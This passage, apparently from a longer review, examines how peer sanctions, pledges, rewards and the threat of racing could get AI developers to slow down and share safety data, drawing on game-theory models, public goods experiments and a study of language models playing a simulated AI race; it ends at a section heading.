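In a short race, an effective sanction has to reduce the offender's chance of winning. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) added a peer sanction that does this in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. A punishing team always plays safe. If its opponent played unsafe in the previous round, the punisher slows the opponent but also loses some speed. As real examples, Han and colleagues suggest reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media and refusing to share and collaborate with the offender.

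If punisher and offender lose the same amount of speed, and that amount is at least s, neither ever finishes the race. Neither gets the prize, though the punisher still pays for its precautions. Punishing teams can then displace unsafe ones throughout the conflict region. In ordinary social dilemmas, by contrast, punishment promotes cooperation only if it harms the punisher much less than the target.

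A weaker sanction solves only part of the problem. If the punisher and the offender each lose 1.125 steps a round, the offender slows from 1.5 to 0.375 and the punisher stops making progress. The offender still wins, but it needs about 264 rounds to finish instead of 67. By Han and colleagues' derivation, punishers then displace unsafe teams only when the risk is above about 0.56, which leaves the problem unsolved for risks between 0.33 and 0.56.

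Second-order free riding appears here too. When every team is safe, punishers have nobody to punish, so they earn the same as safe teams that never punish. Those non-punishing teams can then replace the punishers by chance, after which unsafe play spreads again. Han and colleagues found this cycle in part of the conflict region.

A sanction can also deter too much risk-taking if it slows the offender far more than the punisher. Suppose punishing slows the punisher by 0.3, to a speed of 0.7, and the offender by 1, to 0.5. The punisher then wins the prize, so punishers spread even when the disaster risk is below 0.33, where the teams would have earned more by taking the risk. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, but some of it would be desirable if the public would bear most of the harm from a disaster.

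The model also excludes false accusations, since its punishers act only against teams that really did play unsafe. But a developer that can win by slowing its rival has a reason to accuse that rival, guilty or not. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a competitor might interfere for bad motives, for instance through a cyberattack, but they leave such cases out. Developers that police one another would need some protection against false sanctions.

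Han and colleagues compared punishment with rewards. A rewarding team gives up some speed to make a safe opponent faster, perhaps by lending staff or exchanging knowledge. Rewards reduce unsafe play only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If the giver loses 1.5 and the recipient gains 3, rewarding teams can displace unsafe ones at any risk above 0.44. Rewarding teams remain rare, however, because a safe team that accepts help without giving any always does better than one that gives it. They mainly help ordinary safe teams replace unsafe ones.

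In most of the conflict region, punishment reduced unsafe play at least as well as rewards did. Rewards did better only when giving them greatly lowered the giver's payoff but raised the recipient's by much more. When risk was low, rewards did no harm because they left unsafe teams free to win. Han and colleagues concluded that rewards are the safer choice while the risk is unknown, and that punishment may work better once the risk is known to be high.

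In this model, unlike in the sharing game, Han and colleagues treat exchanging knowledge as a reward for careful development and refusing to exchange it as a penalty for recklessness. A forum that used its safety data this way would withhold it from the developer most likely to cause an accident.

### Punishing only broken pledges

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) looked for a sanction that would work in the conflict region without suppressing risk-taking below it. A regulator could punish unsafe play only when the risk was high enough, but it would have to know the risk of a new technology in advance. Han and colleagues instead let the teams choose whether to commit to safety.

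Before each race, two teams can pledge to play safe. The pledge takes effect only if both agree, and only a team that makes a pledge and then breaks it can be slowed down as a punishment. A team that declines to pledge may play unsafe without penalty. The model includes five strategies:

- Punishers pledge, keep their word and slow down anyone who breaks a pledge. If the other team won't pledge, they play unsafe.
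- Non-punishing pledgers behave in the same way but leave the punishing to others.
- Cheats pledge and then play unsafe.
- Open risk-takers refuse to pledge and play unsafe.
- Independent safe teams refuse to pledge but play safe anyway.

When the disaster risk is low, open risk-takers dominate. Nobody is allowed to punish them, so punishment that hurts its target a lot and the punisher little no longer causes over-regulation. In the lower part of the conflict region, punishers dominate. They play unsafe when an open risk-taker refuses to pledge to them, so the risk-taker gains nothing by refusing and loses the easy victory it would have had over a team that stayed safe. When the risk is high, independent safe teams dominate.

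This result involves two sanctions. Pledge-breakers lose speed, and teams that refuse to pledge lose the benefit of others' restraint. Pledge-breakers survived when punishers gave up a lot relative to the harm they inflicted. Han and colleagues then had an outside institution punish instead. The outcome was similar, though a weaker penalty left more unsafe play in the conflict region.

Most arrangements for sharing safety data already resemble the pledge. For example, a contract among members of the Frontier Model Forum can bind only those who signed it. The model implies that members should penalise a signatory that conceals a serious flaw, but should neither penalise outsiders nor share data with them. However, teams in the model learn after each round whether an opponent broke its pledge, whereas a developer cannot so easily find out that a rival has hidden a jailbreak. The comparison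 is also weaker when a pledge needs more than two parties, because Han and colleagues modelled only pairs and their pledge lapses if either side refuses.

### Restraint without an enforcer

In Han and colleagues' basic race, only reckless developers lose from a disaster. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume instead that a disaster ruins both firms, whoever caused it. They examine whether profit-seeking firms could slow down without government intervention. They wrote the paper in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier models.

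In this model, each of two firms continuously chooses a speed between zero and one. A firm's capability is its total past progress. Its profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Safety research raises a threshold at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster may occur at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The risk may grow as the firm gets further above the threshold. Pausing does not remove the risk immediately, because capabilities above the threshold stay dangerous until safety research catches up.

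Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always move at top speed, with pacing, in which both advance together along the safety threshold. Which can last depends on the effective hazard, a single rate of disaster that summarises the danger of racing from the threshold.

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
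- If it is above (1 − g)α, only pacing is an equilibrium.

In one of their numerical examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A racing firm gains 0.5 more capability per unit of time than a pacing firm. If both firms race, each one's profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1), or 0.5, so racing benefits them jointly when the risk is below 0.5. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up 0.5 × 2, or 1, in profit growth, so it will slow down alone only to avoid a risk greater than 1.

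Between the cutoffs, the firms face an assurance problem. Both prefer joint pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race as well. When Fudenberg and Koh set the effective hazard at 0.9, joint pacing from the threshold is worth 0.40 to each firm and joint racing about 0.345, measured against its initial profits. In their example, a firm with a small lead gets 0.340 if it slows down until its rival catches up and the race then resumes, slightly less than if it never slows down.

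The firms can hold each other to pacing with the threat that if either ever speeds up, both will race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the risk never rises above the upper cutoff, this threat sustains permanent pacing exactly when both firms prefer pacing to racing. The threat is believable in one important respect, because racing is each firm's best reply to a rival that races. But the gains from forgiveness weaken it, as they weaken the threat of permanent withholding.

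A milder response to defection can also sustain cooperation. In the main pacing strategy, a firm that falls behind races only until it has caught up, and then both firms slow down together. A firm that breaks away gains no lasting lead, so it has little reason to try. This response fails if capabilities are already too far ahead of safety, because the leader would face such a long and risky wait for the threshold that it prefers to keep racing.

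Unlike a fine, the threat to resume racing needs no court or regulator. Carrying it out raises the risk of the disaster both firms wanted to avoid, and the public also bears that risk. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' profits, but note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society.

### Hidden capabilities

The threat to race works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between when a firm develops new capabilities and when it deploys them. Until deployment, the capabilities are hidden from the rival and don't affect profits or risk. A firm that breaks away can race unseen for the length of the lag. By the time its rival responds, the first firm has a lead equal to the lag multiplied by 1 − g, and it keeps that lead.

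Below the lower cutoff, firms will not pace, however short the lag is. At or above the upper cutoff, they can pace however long the lag is, although in this version of the model they may also race. Between the cutoffs, pacing can last only if the lag is short enough.

That maximum depends heavily on how dangerous racing is. With the same values of α, β and g, a discount rate of 3, and a risk that stays constant above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum lag of 0.61 (in arbitrary units of time) at a risk of 0.9. At a risk of 0.6, the maximum is only 0.09, about a seventh as long. When firms are less afraid of the disaster itself, they need to catch each other racing much sooner.

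Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company could shorten the lag, and give the research organisation METR as an example. In their model, such an evaluator makes restraint safer by letting each firm see sooner what the other has built. The evaluator doesn't have to punish anyone, because the firms' own threat to race deters defection.

### From slowing down to sharing data

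The assurance problem applies most directly to sharing safety data. A reluctant cooperator is in the same position as a firm between Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs, which will slow down if it expects its rival to do so. The effect of delay also applies.

Withheld safety data is harder to detect, however. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms reveal their capabilities when they release them, because an unreleased model earns nothing. But if a company hides a jailbreak, others may never discover it, and an evaluator who tracked only how capable the company's models were would not help them discover it sooner.

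One defection also has different consequences in a race than in data sharing. If either of two firms races, it pushes the frontier past the safety threshold and endangers both, so its rival's restraint achieves little. But five of six developers can still learn from one another when the sixth withholds its findings.

A developer may also worry less about a rival's flaw than the firms in the model worry about the frontier. In the model, any disaster destroys both firms' profits. If a flaw causes an accident at a rival, a developer that has fixed the same flaw might suffer with the rest of the industry, or it might gain the rival's customers. If it expects to gain, it lacks the shared danger that makes pacing possible in the model, and sharing safety data would need a stronger sanction.

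Sharing could still make pacing easier. Fudenberg and Koh fix the speed of safety progress in advance, but a good exchange of findings would presumably raise it. Suppose the risk above the threshold is constant at 0.9 and sharing raises g from 0.5 to 0.6 in the numerical example. The cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, so pacing becomes the only possible outcome, where racing was also possible before. The firms in the model cannot bring this about, because they have no safety findings to share.

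### Assumed numbers and a missing choice

The models' conclusions are sensitive to the size of the prize, the speed gained by cutting corners and the chance of disaster, none of which anyone has measured. The table uses Han and colleagues' formulas to show, for different speeds, the range of disaster risk in which private and collective interests conflict.

| Speed of unsafe development | Two teams | Five teams |
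|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times safe development | 0.09 to 0.70 | 0.09 to 0.92 |
| 1.5 times | 0.33 to 0.78 | 0.33 to 0.94 |
| 3 times | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.67 to 0.97 |

In the model, when the disaster risk is 0.5, the better policy is to restrain unsafe teams if they are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and to leave them alone if they are three times as fast. A regulator that misjudged the speed would choose the wrong policy even if it knew the risk exactly.

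Both models also simplify the players. In Han and colleagues' model, 100 teams copy whichever teams are doing well. Real AI companies are few, and they can plan ahead, hire lawyers and talk to one another. Fudenberg and Koh's firms do plan ahead, but there are only two, and the economists gave them identical profit formulas partly to keep the mathematics manageable. Neither model shows how much real managers would trust a sanction they had never seen used.

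None of these models includes the choice that matters most for safety data, which is whether to tell a rival about a flaw you have found. Their players decide how fast or how carefully to work. Even a model that is mainly about information can treat it as something players lack. For example, Fudenberg and Koh mention a 2024 model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager that examines how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety.

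In a race model of sharing, each developer would have to discover flaws privately, at a rate its rivals do not know. The model would also have to specify how valuable each finding is to the developer that receives it, which might be very valuable for a jailbreak involving pathogens and almost worthless for a trivial one. It would also have to include the chance that a rival finds the same flaw independently, because that is often the only way concealment is discovered. A modest penalty might be enough if that chance is high, since a developer that stays silent gains only a brief head start and runs a real risk of exposure. If the chance is low, even a severe penalty would rarely be imposed.

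## Laboratory experiments that separate deterrence from reassurance

In the formal models, a reluctant cooperator shares once it is confident enough that its rival will share too. Experiments can show whether real people respond this way when somebody else faces a sanction. Most use a public goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma for a group. Each player receives some money and decides how much of it to contribute. A contribution is worth more to the group than it costs, so everyone gains if everyone contributes, but each player earns most by contributing nothing.

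### Why most punishment experiments mix the two effects

In the usual experiment, people play several rounds, and after each one they see what the others contributed and can pay to reduce another player's earnings. Groups with this option generally contribute more than groups without it, and players who lose money in one round often contribute more in the next. Researchers have often concluded that the penalties turned free riders into cooperators.

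Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, call it premature to conclude that punishment deters free riders. A penalized free rider has usually also seen the rest of the group contribute generously, and may contribute more in the next round because of that example rather than fear of another penalty. Several well-known studies do not control for the group's average contribution. In experiments with pairs, a defector's next move depended heavily on whether the partner had cooperated, and punishment had no further effect once researchers controlled for this. Raihani and Bshary cite similar results for larger groups.

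Repetition also lets one effect trigger the other. One player contributes more to avoid a penalty, a conditional cooperator sees this and contributes more too, and the first player then responds to the second. Comparing groups with and without punishment measures the total effect, but not how much of it is deterrence.

An experiment by Kirchkamp and Mill, described by Raihani and Bshary, suggests that reassurance can account for more of the effect of a threat of punishment than deterrence does. The threat increased the number of free riders, yet total contributions rose because conditional cooperators gave more. They seem to have expected, wrongly, that the threat would deter others. Players who can see one another's contributions would soon discover such a mistake, but developers might not notice that a rival is hiding its findings and could go on sharing with it.

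### How many people cooperate conditionally

Reassurance can only work on conditional cooperators. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked players how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. About half would contribute more if the others did, and about a third would contribute little or nothing regardless. Shinada and Yamagishi claim, citing other experiments, that an overwhelming majority of players are conditional cooperators.

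Even a minority of committed free riders matters in a small industry. If a third of AI developers were committed free riders, a group of six would have a more than 90% chance of including at least one. Nobody has measured the proportion among companies, but a sanction that only reassured members would probably leave at least one member of such a group withholding safety data.

### One player at risk or all three

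To separate the two effects, Shinada and Yamagishi had people play only once, so nobody could react to anyone else's choice. In Study 1, they gave 157 first-year students at Hokkaido University 800 yen each (about seven US dollars at the time) and put them in groups of three. The other two players each received the full amount a student contributed, so a student who gave up 100 yen earned the others 200 yen in total. If all three contributed everything, each would finish with 1,600 yen.

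Some students played without a penalty. Others learned that the experimenter might penalise any of the three players who kept money back. The rest learned that they alone faced a penalty and that their partners did not know about it. They had a reason to fear the penalty but no reason to expect more from their partners, so any increase in their contributions over those of students who played without a penalty measures deterrence. Any further increase when all three players faced the penalty measures reassurance.

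The table shows average contributions in yen and how much students said afterwards they had expected their partners to contribute. Study 2 used a different kind of penalty.

| Who faced a penalty | Study 1: contributed | Study 1: expected | Study 2: contributed | Study 2: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 240 | 274 | 238 | 236 |
| The participant only | 346 | 329 | 324 | 286 |
| All three players | 435 | 401 | 414 | 371 |

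In Study 1, deterrence added about 106 yen and reassurance about 90. Both effects were statistically significant at the 5% level, but their standard errors imply wide 95% confidence intervals of about 20 to 190 yen for deterrence and 5 to 175 for reassurance. Reassurance could therefore have been stronger than deterrence or almost negligible.

Raihani and Bshary list Shinada and Yamagishi's study among those in which the effects of punishment may be confused with the effects of following the group. That criticism doesn't apply to a game that people play only once, because they have no earlier contributions to follow.

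The students' expectations make the result harder to interpret. Students who faced a penalty that applied only to them expected their partners to contribute more than students who played without penalties did, although their partners had never heard of the penalty. Shinada and Yamagishi think they were projecting their own behaviour onto others. If these students already held this mistaken belief when they chose, part of the 106 yen was due to reassurance rather than deterrence. If they formed it afterwards, their answers are weak evidence of why they contributed.

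Resentment could bias the estimates in the opposite direction. A student who faced the penalty alone knew that the other two could keep everything without being penalized, and may have contributed less because this seemed unfair. The difference in contributions between that student and one in a group where all three faced the penalty would then overstate the effect of reassurance.

### Why a weak penalty had any effect

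The penalty in Study 1 was too small to make contributing profitable. A penalised student lost half of the money they had kept. Where all three players faced the penalty, the experimenters imposed it on a random 20% of those who kept anything. A student who kept 100 yen therefore lost 10 yen on average, and would have lost only 50 yen if the penalty had been certain. Students knew only that the risk rose with the amount they kept.

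A student who cared only about money would have contributed nothing in any version of the game and expected nothing from partners who thought the same way. Both effects must therefore have depended on other motives. Shinada and Yamagishi suggest that people react to the social meaning of punishment. Calling a penalty a punishment implies that keeping the money is wrong, and each player can assume that the others feel the same pressure.

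Some students may also have been close to contributing already and needed only a small push. A modest fine for withholding safety data might work similarly on a developer that already thinks it ought to share, but it would do little to change one that treats the fine as a business expense.

### When players punish one another

In Study 2, Shinada and Yamagishi tested a peer sanction on 144 students. After seeing what one partner had contributed, a player could spend up to 200 yen to punish that partner, and each yen spent reduced the partner's earnings by two yen. The instructions used the neutral word "reduce" instead of "punish". Each player who could be punished had only one possible punisher, so the threat was equally strong whether one player or all three faced it.

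The estimates in Study 2 were close to those in Study 1, at 86 yen for deterrence and 91 yen for reassurance, but neither effect alone was significant at the 5% level (p = 0.10 and p = 0.09). The threat of punishment clearly raised contributions, by an average of 131 yen across the two conditions that included it. Study 2 alone doesn't establish how much of that increase came from deterrence and how much from reassurance.

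The two studies agree closely, so they are more convincing together. Averaging the two estimates, weighted by their precision, gives a reassurance effect of about 90 yen with a standard error of 33, which chance alone would rarely produce. This average assumes that penalties imposed by an experimenter and by a fellow player are equivalent, which they may not be.

Only 12 of the 46 students in the groups where everyone faced punishment paid to punish. They punished 39% of partners who had contributed less than they had, but also 18% of those who had contributed more. Contributions rose anyway, because everyone chose how much to give before any punishment took place. After subtracting the cost of punishing, the gain was about 108 yen per person when all three members faced punishment, but only 19 yen when one did.

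### Players who knew that others were immune

Study 2 also produced evidence against reassurance. When only one student faced punishment, Shinada and Yamagishi filled the other two places with real players, who knew about that student's position but were immune themselves. Only one of them could punish the student at risk.

These immune players expected their partners to contribute 326 and 314 yen on average, well above the 236 yen that students expected in groups without punishment. Their own contributions averaged 270 and 198 yen, compared with 238 in groups without punishment, but individual contributions varied so much that these differences mean little. A penalty on one other player raised their expectations without making them contribute more.

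Shinada and Yamagishi offer two explanations. The presence of one other person who could free ride safely may have discouraged immune players from cooperating. Alternatively, reassurance may strengthen deterrence but have no effect on someone who faces no penalty. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every immune player had a partner who was also immune.

If the problem was a partner who couldn't be punished, sanctions that cover most AI developers might reassure far fewer of them than sanctions that cover all. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, for example, would still have rivals that faced no penalty under the agreement. If reassurance needs deterrence to work, a regulator would have to threaten a reluctant developer as well as its rivals to win it over, even if the regulator already trusted that developer.

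### Stronger penalties on other people

Earlier experiments had found that a penalty on one person can change what others do. Eek, Loukopoulos and colleagues (2002), in *Spill‐over effects of intermittent costs for defection in social dilemmas*, called this a spill-over. As Shinada and Yamagishi describe the results, people in groups of five cooperated more when another member faced a fee for defecting, but only if the fee was larger than the cost of cooperating.

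This fits the sharing game, where a reluctant cooperator can fully rely on a rival only if the sanction on that rival is strong. The immune players in Study 2 were relying on someone who faced only a weak penalty, which may be why they held back.

In a second experiment, Eek and colleagues found a large spill-over among prosocials, who give weight to other people's outcomes, while proselfs, who mainly pursue their own, seemed unaffected. This supports the idea that reassurance works on people who would like to cooperate but does little for those who would rather take advantage of others.

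It is less clear why Shinada and Yamagishi found reassurance with weak penalties when Eek and colleagues did not. The reason may be who faced the penalty, because in both of Shinada and Yamagishi's studies the extra contributions appeared when every player faced it. Wording is a less likely reason. Eek and colleagues described a fee, while Shinada and Yamagishi's Study 1 referred to punishment, but the estimates in their Study 2 were similar without the word "punishment".

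### Trust and support for sanctions

People who distrust others have more to gain from reassurance. In *The provision of a sanctioning system as a public good*, Yamagishi (1986) let players pay into a fund for penalising the member who contributed least to their group. Players with low trust were more willing to pay into it than trusting players were. They seem to have held back from contributing to the group partly because they expected others to exploit them, not because they opposed cooperation.

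Yamagishi later repeated the experiment with 48 groups of four North Americans, and the main findings held. The Americans trusted others more than the Japanese players had and cooperated more without sanctions, but he did not find the difference he had predicted in how much the two nationalities would pay for sanctions. Distrust may therefore explain differences in support for sanctions between individual players but not between countries.

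Support for a sanction doesn't guarantee it will work. In a 2013 review of 83 studies with 7,361 participants in 18 societies, Balliet and Van Lange found that punishment raised cooperation more in societies with high trust than in those with low trust. They suggest that people in high-trust societies can count on one another to contribute and to punish free riders. Raihani and Bshary caution that the review shows signs of publication bias towards studies in which punishment worked.

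Distrustful AI developers might therefore be willing to pay for an enforcement body but still doubt that it would act against a powerful member. They would have little reason to share more safety data until it did.

### An AI race played for money

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) used a setting closer to AI development, although it had no sanctions. Online volunteers played in pairs as competing companies, in a version of the race that Han and colleagues had modelled. The main analysis included 338 people. As in the model's main example, an unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of one, and it also paid more in every round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the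 prize.

Choosing unsafe development exposed the winner to a private risk of losing everything. A player who always chose it faced the maximum risk, and one who chose it half the time faced half that risk. The researchers originally planned to compare maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and players chose unsafe development in about 56% of rounds in both versions. The researchers later added a version with a maximum risk of 10%, in which players chose unsafe development in 64% of rounds, a statistically significant difference from the other two versions.

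The rules may partly explain why the higher risk made so little difference. Against an opponent that always played safe, a single unsafe move in a nine-round race was enough to win the whole prize. With a maximum risk of 90%, that move carried only a 10% risk of losing everything. Its expected payoff was about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying safe and splitting the prize. With a maximum of 60%, the expected payoff of the unsafe move was about 103. But most players made considerably more than one unsafe move, and at the average rate of unsafe play, raising the maximum from 60% to 90% increased a winner's risk from about 34% to 51%.

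The private risk was part of the game's technology, not a sanction imposed on a player for breaking an agreement. It also fell only on winners, whereas a fine for withholding safety data could fall on any developer. Both players in a pair faced the same maximum risk, so the experiment couldn't have separated deterrence from reassurance even if the risk had been a fine.

A rival's conduct predicted whether a player would choose unsafe development better than the level of risk did. In one analysis, the odds of a player choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so. Fernández Domingos and Han call this finding exploratory because they looked for it after their planned comparisons had shown no effect. The association was weaker and narrowly missed the 5% significance level in a statistical model they had registered in advance, which allowed each pair its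 own general tendency to take risks. They also caution that the association doesn't prove that one player's move caused the other's, since both players were responding to everything that had happened earlier in the race.

Players who copied an unsafe move might have been conditional cooperators who no longer trusted their rival, or they might have feared losing the prize. If they were assured that the rival would stay safe, conditional cooperators would stay safe too, but players who mainly wanted to win would see an opportunity, because one unsafe move would then win the whole prize. Developers in a close race might respond to a trustworthy rival in either way.

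### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (version dated August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had AI language models play the race. Across seven models, the share of unsafe moves in the first five rounds ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 would do, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on its position in the race.

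A model can make a plausible move without following the game. In a separate check by Pham and colleagues, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but only 22% of those that required it to update the state of the race. Changing a description of the company executive's appetite for risk raised unsafe play by 50 percentage points or more in every model they tested this way. They call their results exploratory and limit them to these models and prompts. The results are not evidence about how the companies that build the models would behave.

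### From students to AI companies

Random assignment is the main strength of Shinada and Yamagishi's experiments. Students who faced a penalty along with their partners had no special reason to be more generous to begin with than those who faced it alone, so the difference in Study 1 is good evidence that exposing everyone to the penalty changed behaviour. Records of real companies rarely allow such a clean comparison, because companies that accept strict rules may already be more cooperative.

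The sizes of the deterrence and reassurance effects measured in the laboratory don't carry over to companies. Shinada and Yamagishi warn that the relative size of the two effects depends on the costs and benefits in the game. The economist Simon Gächter and his colleagues found that people in prisoner's dilemma experiments cooperate more when they gain more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection by a wider margin. A developer that learned little from its rivals' findings would probably share less than one that learned a lot, even if both faced the same sanction.

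Students can also afford to be generous with 800 yen. A lead in AI might be worth billions of dollars, and executives have to justify to their investors giving it up. That could weaken the social pressure that seems to have made such small penalties effective. A company with lawyers and analysts might estimate its chance of being caught more carefully than students who didn't know the odds. Deterrence would then depend more on the size of the fine than it did in these experiments.

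The students played once and anonymously, whereas AI developers deal with a few known rivals for years. Repeated dealing may already give developers some of the reassurance that a sanction gave the students. Developers also have more ways to respond to a defector. Raihani and Bshary report that people outside the laboratory are often unwilling to punish defectors at a loss to themselves and prefer to withhold help or avoid them. Study 2, where the only possible response was to pay for a penalty, may therefore exaggerate how readily companies would accept such a loss.

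Punishers in Study 2 also knew exactly how much their target had contributed, but an AI developer's rivals would not know this. An experiment closer to sharing safety data would let players hide what they had found. The experimenter would discover only some of the hidden findings, and would fine either one player or everyone for hiding them.

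## Laboratory evidence on what punishing costs and when it backfires

The students in Shinada and Yamagishi's experiment contributed more when they faced a penalty, but a sanction can raise contributions and still leave the group worse off. This happens when the amounts that punishers spend and their targets lose together exceed the value of the extra cooperation.

### Contributions and earnings

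Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, set the pattern for most later research. They put 112 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per round. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every group member, including the contributor. If everyone contributed everything, each earned 32 tokens, and if nobody contributed, each kept 20. A free rider among three full contributors earned 44, while the other three earned 24.

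Each student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, students saw what the others had contributed and could assign each of them up to ten penalty points. Each point cut the target's earnings from that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30. Some students stayed in the same group throughout, while others joined a new random group every round. The table shows average contributions out of 20.

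| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In 2002 the same two economists published another experiment, in which no two players met twice. Contributions again rose with punishment and collapsed without it.

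Punishment improved earnings much less than contributions. In the first round of the 1999 experiment, groups with punishment earned about 40% less than groups without it. Fixed groups with punishment were ahead by the fourth round and changing groups by the ninth, and in the last round their advantages were roughly 20% and 10%. By the game's payoff formula, the higher contributions in the last round should have raised earnings in fixed groups by about 41%, so penalties and the cost of imposing them used up about half of the gain. According to Roberts (2013) in *When Punishment Pays*, these losses exceeded the gain in the shorter 2002 experiment, so individuals and groups both earned less with punishment than without it.

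### 360 versions of the game

Researchers have argued for years about whether punishment does more good than harm, partly because each team ran a slightly different game. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size (2 to 20 players), number of rounds (1 to 30), the value of contributions, and whether players could chat. They tested 360 combinations on 7,100 online participants, and paired each game that allowed punishment with an otherwise identical game that didn't.

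Punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of players' money in a first wave of experiments and from 74% to 82% in a second. Alsobay and colleagues compared earnings across different games on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. Punishment lowered the average score from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave. In the second, the score fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

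These averages hide large differences between games. In the first wave, the effect of punishment ranged from a 43% gain (0.56 to 0.80) to a 44% loss (0.78 to 0.44). The researchers had run most of those games only once, so they pooled similar ones to get these estimates. In the second wave, they repeated each game about ten times, and the effect ranged from a 29% gain to a 44% loss. Even this range is probably wider than the true one, because the most extreme of 20 estimates are partly extreme by chance. The researchers calculated that real differences between the games accounted for 37% of the variation in the second wave, and sampling error for the rest.

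Alsobay and colleagues then tested how well a statistical model and people could predict the results. The model, trained on the first wave, explained about half of the variation in how groups with punishment performed in the second. The average forecasts of 53 academics and of 500 members of the public were both hardly better than guessing the same figure for every game, and none of these 553 people beat the model. Even specialists' confident intuitions about how a penalty would affect a forum of AI developers therefore deserve some suspicion.

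### Which conditions AI developers share

To find out which features mattered, the researchers scrambled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much worse the model's predictions became.

| Feature | Rise in prediction error | Effect in the games | Position of AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 60% | Punishment worked better when players could chat | They can talk, within the limits of competition law |
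| Default | 18% | Depended on whether players could contribute part of their money | Findings stay private unless a company shares them |
| Number of rounds | 11.5% | Longer games helped only when players could chat | No fixed end, but a company that expects to win soon may see a short game |
| Rewards | 4.6% | Punishment worked better when players could also reward one another | They can share more with generous partners |
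| Cost and impact of punishment | Close to zero | No clear effect | Varies with the sanction |

Communication is the most encouraging feature for developers. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that it lets players agree on what they expect of one another and keeps them from collectively punishing the same person too heavily. Developers could use it to agree in advance how many days a company may take to repair its own model before it must tell the others, so that fewer would mistake a reasonable delay for defection.

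Members could also change the default by contract. When players could contribute any amount, punishment worked better if their money started in the common fund and they had to withdraw it. When they had to contribute everything or nothing, that default made punishment work worse. Developers are closer to the first case because they can share part of a finding. Members might agree that security teams pass on every serious jailbreak automatically unless an executive objects in writing. Written objections would also give auditors a record to check.

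The cost and impact of punishment mattered surprisingly little, given that the size of the fine is decisive in the sharing game. One explanation from Alsobay and colleagues is that their model picked up accidental patterns in the first wave. Another is that the setting matters more than the penalty. Their players also contributed over 70% of their money without punishment, so most may not have needed a large fine.

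The 14 features did not include secrecy. In every game, players saw exactly how many coins each of the others had contributed. The experiment included groups as small as the Frontier Model Forum, but it did not test the Forum's main difficulty, which is that members can hide what they find.

### Punishing the people who contribute

Some players punish those who have contributed as much as they did or more. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, call this antisocial punishment. They had 1,120 students in 16 cities play the same ten-round game in fixed groups of four. A player could spend one token to deduct three from another player. The table shows average contributions out of 20 in six of the cities.

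| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, and in the other five the difference was not statistically significant. Students in every city punished free riders about as harshly, but the cities differed much more in how harshly students punished contributors. Groups contributed less in cities where students punished contributors more harshly (a rank correlation of −0.90). A free rider has little reason to contribute more if contributors are punished as well.

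Revenge seems to be a common motive. Across the 16 cities combined, students who had lost money to punishment in one round were more likely to punish contributors in the next. They didn't know who had punished them, but they had reason to suspect the generous players. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some players resented generous members for making them look bad. A developer that discloses many of its own flaws could cause similar resentment if journalists asked its rivals why they had disclosed so few.

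Students punished contributors more in countries with a weaker rule of law and a greater tolerance of tax evasion and benefit fraud. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal punishment probably works better alongside effective courts and police than as a substitute for them. That conclusion is based on correlations across 16 groups of students, and many other differences between the countries could explain those correlations. If the conclusion also holds for companies, peer sanctions among developers would be least reliable where there is no regulator or enforceable contract to support them.

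### Retaliation

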